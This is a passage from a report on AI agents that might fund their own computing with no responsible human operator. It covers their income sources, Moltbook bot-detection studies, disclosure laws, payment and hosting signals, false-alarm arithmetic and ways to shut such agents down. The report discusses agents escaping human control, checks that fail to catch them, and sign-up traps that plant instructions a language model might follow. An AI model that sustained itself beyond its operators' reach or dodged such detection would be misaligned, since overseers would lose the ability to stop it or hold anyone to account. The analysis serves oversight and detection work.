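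A recognizable personality might also protect a worker from price competition, because clients who like a particular agent may stay with it when an anonymous rival charges 10 percent less. In the growth example, a 10 percent fall in income would reduce the surplus from $5 to $2.10, so even modest loyalty could determine whether the agent can afford copies.

### The first, the most numerous and the richest

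The first independent agent will more likely get its money from attention than from paid work. It needs only one generous donor or one burst of speculation, and a creator who wants to prove its independence. Spore.fun's surviving agent had $114,072 in May 2025, enough to run for 13 years at a dollar an hour if the agent could spend all of it and the developers gave up their off switch. No agent doing paid work has come nearly as close to independence. The main alternative is an agent whose creator gives it a large sum.

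Cheaper computing would help both kinds of agent. At ten cents an hour, a $5,000 gift would pay for 5.7 years, and many more people could afford to give that much. A worker would need to earn only $2.40 a day. Even the 17 cents an hour that Vechen claims would cover one agent's computing, though not that of its 40 assistants. If an independently checked trial showed a working agent covering its costs for several months, the first independent agent could easily be a worker instead.

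Paid work is more likely than attention to produce large numbers of agents, because each copy can look for different customers. But this requires agents to earn a surplus, and honest agents have not yet shown they can. If takedowns are slow, fraudulent agents could outnumber both workers and entertainers. Companions could also become very numerous, but a companion that relies on one user's payments is not independent.

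If customers keep spending the same total, a tenfold fall in costs would let the market support ten times as many workers. They would not necessarily multiply faster, because the growth rate stays at 5 percent a day if competition reduces income, running costs and the price of a new copy by the same proportion. More capable models would further increase the number of workers the market can support by opening new kinds of work, unless clients use those models to do the work themselves.

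The richest agent would currently be an entertainer. Truth Terminal's wallet held $43 million on paper in January 2025, while the most successful store in AI Village's contest earned a $126 profit. People controlled both sums, and nobody could have sold all of Truth Terminal's tokens at their quoted prices, but the gap is too large for these problems to reverse it. Fame also concentrates money in one wallet, whereas a population of freelance agents would divide it among thousands.

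Of the judgments here, this one is the most likely to change as agents become more capable. A single agent can write a software product that serves a million customers, so the product's income can be as concentrated as a celebrity's. It can also be much steadier. An agent able to build and run such a product could become richer than any persona, though a persona that was already rich would have a head start because it could pay for years of failed products before one succeeded.

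## How could each kind of agent be detected?

Agents that fund themselves through attention are easier to detect because they have to perform in public. Agents that fund themselves through paid work look much like ordinary online businesses, but they are easier to stop once they are found because they usually have little money in reserve. In both cases, it is much easier to learn that an account belongs to an AI than whether anyone is still in charge of it.

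### Three separate questions

Most detection methods try to find out whether a person or a program is behind an account. To recognize an independent agent, an investigator needs the answers to three questions:

- Does an AI run the account?
- Does the AI control the money?
- Does a responsible operator stand behind it, meaning someone who can stop it and will answer for what it does?

For an independent agent, the answers are yes, yes and no. For most of the familiar cases, the first answer is also yes, but the other two differ.

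| Account | Does an AI run it? | Does the AI control the money? | Is there a responsible operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal, 2024 | Partly: a model wrote the posts and Ayrey chose among them | No | Yes, Ayrey |
| Neuro-sama | Yes | No | Yes, Vedal |
| Spore.fun's surviving agent | Yes | Largely, under set rules | Yes, developers with an off switch |
| A person pretending to be an AI | No | No | Yes, but hidden |
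| An independent agent | Yes | Yes | No |

The timing and wording of posts may show that a program wrote them, but not who holds the key to a wallet. Arkham could count Truth Terminal's tokens because anyone can read the blockchain, but the public learned who managed the wallet only because Ayrey announced it.

Secure hardware can provide better evidence about control. Xu explains that it can prove which program ran and that nobody altered it. Hu and Rong describe how the agents in Spore.fun created their login details for X inside such hardware. But a proof that a program ran unaltered helps only if someone reads the program and checks it for an off switch.

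The hardest thing to establish is that an agent has no operator. Operators can come forward to prove that they exist, but those who stay silent may be dead, uninterested, or avoiding questions about their taxes. A platform could ask each operator to confirm every month that they still supervise their agent. It could then list the agents whose operators don't reply, which would be shorter and more useful than a list of all AI accounts.

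### What a public persona gives away

A persona that wants money from strangers must tell them where to send it, so its appeals are public, and so is its wallet address if it takes cryptocurrency. An investigator can list every payment into and out of the wallet. Payments to a hosting company or a model supplier suggest that the persona is using its income to buy computing.

Outsiders can see much less when fans pay through a site such as Twitch, which records who receives the money but doesn't publish those records. A private companion may leave no public trace, since it talks to only one person, who also pays the bill.

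Researchers can also test how a persona treats people. An outsider could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye test, or Cheng and colleagues' measure of flattery, on any persona that answers messages. A regulator could use the results to protect customers.

However, these tests are poor at finding independent agents. Companies ran all the companion apps whose personas pressured departing users, so flattery and pleading are common among personas with operators. An independent agent that earned money by telling jokes might show neither.

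Shared wording is another clue, since accounts that repeat the same unusual phrases may have the same operator. But they may instead use the same model, as most of the Spiral Personas did. The largest study of such clues covered a site where every account was supposed to be an AI.

### People posing as AIs on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, most of them running on OpenClaw. Within days, its accounts had apparently founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. Some prominent people in technology took this as a sign of what AI would soon do on its own.

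The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 each. A person could register agents in bulk or post as if they were an agent, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

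Even an account that really belonged to an AI usually had a person behind it. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* explains that owners told their agents to join and then claimed the accounts through X. Some people had a financial reason to make the agents look more independent than they were. Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that a related memecoin rose 1,800 percent on the idea that the machines had become sentient.

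Li tried to separate the agents that acted on their own from those that people were prompting. OpenClaw agents wake up on a schedule, which on Moltbook meant every four hours or more, so Li expected an agent left alone to post at regular intervals. The measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent fell into the autonomous group, 54.8 percent fell into the human-influenced group, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six themes that attracted wide attention, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

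The unsecured database is stronger evidence of human involvement than these percentages. Li didn't know the true status of any account, so the method's error rate is unknown, and 82 percent of accounts had posted too little to classify. The main check on the method was a shutdown after the security breach, when the site cancelled every agent's login. Li reports that irregular accounts dominated the first six hours after the site reopened, and concludes that people came back first. But Li also attributes a rise in regular accounts over the first few days to scheduled agents coming back before people did, which conflicts with that conclusion. A person also had to restore each account's login, so a quick return may show only that the account's owner was paying attention.

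Irregular timing is also common among accounts that are plainly automatic. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active accounts and found that 99 had irregular timing. One had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them, which no person could do by hand. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Li counted only posts and this one also counted comments.

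A strict schedule can produce irregular gaps between posts. Suppose an agent runs every four hours and publishes ten items within a few seconds. Nine of every ten gaps are close to zero and the tenth is close to 240 minutes, so the average is 24 minutes and the standard deviation is 72. The CoV is therefore 3, far into Li's human-influenced range, even though no person was involved. A person who posted by hand at nine every morning would score close to zero.

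Timing worked better for linking accounts to one another. Four accounts wrote about 32 percent of the comments in one of Li's samples. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a single operator. A search for repeated phrases would probably have missed these accounts, because their comments were more varied than average. It would instead have found many unrelated accounts writing about "my human", a phrase Li traces to the site's instructions for agents.

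Moltbook also tried testing whether its members were AIs. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, about a fifth of them less than a second after the previous one. The site briefly suspended this account for failing to prove that it was an AI. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) does not assume that the accounts it studied were non-human, even though the busiest published 6,384 posts in 15 days.

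Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive praising Moltbook's registry, in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners." A reliable registry of this kind would show who had enrolled an agent, which posting patterns can't, but not whether that person still supervised the agent or had access to its money.

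### Platform rules and disclosure laws

Some platforms ask people to disclose that their accounts are automated. X lets them add a label that names the operator's own account. If the label is honest, it shows both that the account is automated and who runs it.

Several laws in force in 2026 also require disclosure:

- A California law in force since 2019 forbids anyone to mislead a person in the state about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It is less clear whether this covers a bot that asks for a gift.
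- Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion apps to tell users that a persona is not human if a reasonable person might think it was.
- Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

These laws help customers of businesses that obey them, but they reveal little about who controls the money. They apply to people and companies, so if no one operates an agent, the authorities have nobody to fine unless they can trace its developer. A persona such as Truth Terminal could comply easily, because its audience came to see an AI.

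Disclosure can put an honest agent at a disadvantage. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published two emails whose senders described themselves as autonomous AI agents. One claimed to have had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, under rules that barred it from claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. It said that in the first 20 hours, other obstacles had stopped it before any identity check could. Websites required CAPTCHAs or older accounts, or flagged connections from data centers as suspicious, and payment companies took longer to pay out than the time it had left.

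The sender complained that websites reject bots that identify themselves just as they reject bots that don't. If so, websites give bots no reason to be honest. Schneier did not verify the emails, and the example of Moltbook suggests that a person could have written them.

The other email described a trap for careless bots. Its sender had read the sign-up questions of 257 linked discussion sites and found that eight sites included an instruction that a person would ignore but a language model might follow. Traps like these can catch a program filling in a form, but they can't distinguish a hobbyist's supervised assistant from an agent without an operator.

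### What companies can see of paid work

An agent that works for clients doesn't need an audience, so the public may notice little. But its business passes through several companies, and each of them sees part of it.

| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Payment firm | The account holder's identity, the payers and the amounts | Whether a person or a program chose each payment |
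| Freelance site | Identity documents, logins, messages and finished work | How the account holder spends the money afterwards |
| Hosting company | Who pays for a server, and how often it contacts a model supplier | The content of encrypted messages |
| Model supplier | The agent's instructions, and the text it reads and writes | The agent's dealings with other suppliers |

An identity check confirms that a particular person opened an account, but not who does the work. When AI Village's agents sold merchandise, an organizer lent them his details for verification. A payment firm would have found a real, responsible person and learned nothing about the AI. That is a fairly good result if the aim is to find independent agents, because these agents had an organizer who could have closed the shop.

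*Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies look for servers that frequently call language models and monitor them for dangerous behavior. The first step would produce a very long list, because customer-service chatbots and translation websites make the same calls. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how programs buy computing. A server that calls a model all day and also rents more servers, without anyone logging in, deserves more attention than one that only calls a model.

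Model suppliers have the most revealing evidence, because the requests they receive might include a wallet balance, a list of clients and an instruction to the agent to keep itself running. But a novelist's draft or a test such as Vending-Bench might include the same things, so a supplier that blocked every such request would also block researchers who study the problem.

Agent identifiers could make honest agents easier to recognize. In Xu's proposal, an agent issues its own identifier when it starts, then collects signed statements from others about its skills and any misconduct. Clients could look up its record for each kind of work. The design deliberately leaves out a human sponsor, so it would help a client choose an agent for a programming job but wouldn't help anyone find the agent's operator. Because new identifiers are so easy to create, clients also have little reason to trust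 one without a history. Meta's description of Moltbook's registry, by contrast, suggests identifiers that lead to a person.

Payment systems for machines differ in a similar way. Qu and colleagues mention two, x402 and Google's AP2. AP2 uses signed records of what a user has authorized, so a payment can be traced to that user. Payments through x402 typically move a dollar-linked cryptocurrency between wallets on a public blockchain, so outsiders can count them.

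Payment records could reveal a self-funding agent. If money from customers enters a wallet and leaves only to pay for servers and model use, month after month, nobody is taking a profit. That would be suspicious, because most business operators eventually want to be paid. It would not be proof, since an operator might be reinvesting or saving the income.

### A comparison with North Korean IT workers

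Companies have already had to look for remote workers who lie about who they are. North Korea has sent thousands of programmers to earn money abroad under false identities. In May 2022, the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI published a list of warning signs for freelance sites and payment firms. The signs included accounts that stayed logged in for days at a time, several accounts that shared one internet address, and frequent transfers of earnings abroad.

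An AI freelancer might show some of the same signs, especially the long hours. So might a lawful agency whose staff work in shifts.

Behavior after hiring has sometimes exposed impostors whom identity checks missed. In 2024, the security training company KnowBe4 hired a programmer who had passed four video interviews and a background check. It discovered the deception when the laptop it had sent him began loading malicious software. In another case, a woman in Arizona kept company laptops in her home for workers using false identities, who earned more than $17 million from over 300 companies before the US government prosecuted her. The scheme needed a person at a real address, whom investigators could find.

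The comparison has serious limits. An AI agent may need no laptop, address or helper. Sanctions also make it illegal to employ these workers, so a company that finds one knows what to do, but most AI agents are lawful, and a company that finds one must still ask who is responsible for it. The public cases include only workers whom investigators discovered, so they can't be used to estimate what share of such workers could be detected from the warning signs, or how many innocent freelancers show the same signs.

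### Why most alarms would be false

Even an excellent detector performs badly when it searches for something very rare. Suppose a platform has one million accounts, of which 100 belong to independent agents. A detector catches 99 percent of those agents and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. It will produce:

- 100 × 0.99 = 99 correct alarms
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

So fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, the whole list would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's working time. In general, if b is the share of accounts that belong to independent agents, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of other accounts that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is:

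s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one account in 10,000.

Real detectors may be much worse than this. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its tool for recognizing AI-written text caught 26 percent of such text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. It withdrew the tool that year because of its low accuracy. At those rates, the platform would find 26 of the 100 agents and wrongly flag about 90,000 other accounts. Newer tools may be more accurate, but recognizing AI writing is only a step toward recognizing an independent agent. Nobody can yet measure how accurately a detector identifies independent agents, because there is no confirmed one to test it on.

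The problem remains even if the detector is very good at recognizing AI accounts. Suppose AIs run 200,000 of the million accounts, including the 100 independent ones. A detector of AI accounts with the same error rates would flag 198,000 of them correctly and 8,000 people by mistake, so 96 percent of the accounts it flagged would be run by AIs. But only 99 of those 206,000 flagged accounts would belong to independent agents.

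Narrowing the search first helps. Suppose investigators use payment records to identify 5,000 accounts that buy computing from their own income and pay nothing to any person, and 90 of the 100 independent agents are among them. If the original detector kept the same error rates within this group, it would give about 89 correct alarms and 49 false ones. The search would miss 11 agents, but a small team could review every alarm in two weeks. This works only if the detector uses evidence other than the payments, because two tests based on the same evidence produce the same errors.

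### The costs of looking harder

The most useful evidence is often the most private. Combining payment records with logins and the text that people send to language models would give a few companies a detailed view of their customers' lives and businesses. Most of the customers these companies examined would have done nothing wrong. In the first example above, a freelance site that held back $200 from every flagged account would withhold about $2 million from people it had flagged by mistake.

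Asking the account holder to confirm that someone is responsible for the account would be a gentler response to an alarm. A false alarm would then take a few minutes to resolve instead of depriving the holder of a week's income. The request would still burden people without identity documents and operators with good reasons to stay anonymous.

Platforms that treat every program as a threat also harm lawful agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that acceptable agents may become very hard to distinguish from unacceptable ones, because many agents will act with some independence while a responsible person remains in control. A platform that let such agents register openly would have fewer unexplained accounts to investigate.

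Stricter checks would also push some agents toward services that don't monitor their customers. Qu and colleagues argue that central control can therefore make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't prevent them altogether. That is probably right, but making them rarer would still help. Marketplaces without such checks, such as the one sami openlife joined, currently offer little paid work, so an agent limited to them would struggle to cover its costs. On another, Schneier's correspondent found that the only task that would pay out in time required a $13.27 deposit for the chance to earn $10.50.

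### Stopping an agent after finding it

A platform can silence a famous persona in a day by closing its account. This cuts off future gifts, and a replacement account would have to rebuild its audience. But the platform can't take back what the persona has already received. If the persona alone controlled its wallet, a gift as large as Andreessen's could keep it running for years. To stop it, someone would have to persuade its hosts and model suppliers to refuse its business. The public wallet might help investigators identify those suppliers.

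Paid work is easier to interrupt. Freelance sites and payment firms can withhold earnings until a verified person claims them, and an agent that barely breaks even can't wait long. If it had saved one week's costs, it would stop within about a week. An agent that took cryptocurrency directly from its clients would be harder to cut off, but it would have fewer potential clients.

This advantage shrinks as the number of agents grows. Investigators might have to find many of a thousand anonymous workers individually, because each has separate clients and accounts, whereas a persona's income depends on one recognizable character. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the problem to Emotet, a network of malicious software that authorities in eight countries jointly shut down in 2021. It was spreading again within a year. The essay therefore urges hosting companies, model suppliers and payment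 firms to agree on their plans before such agents appear, so that they can act while there are few enough to remove one at a time.
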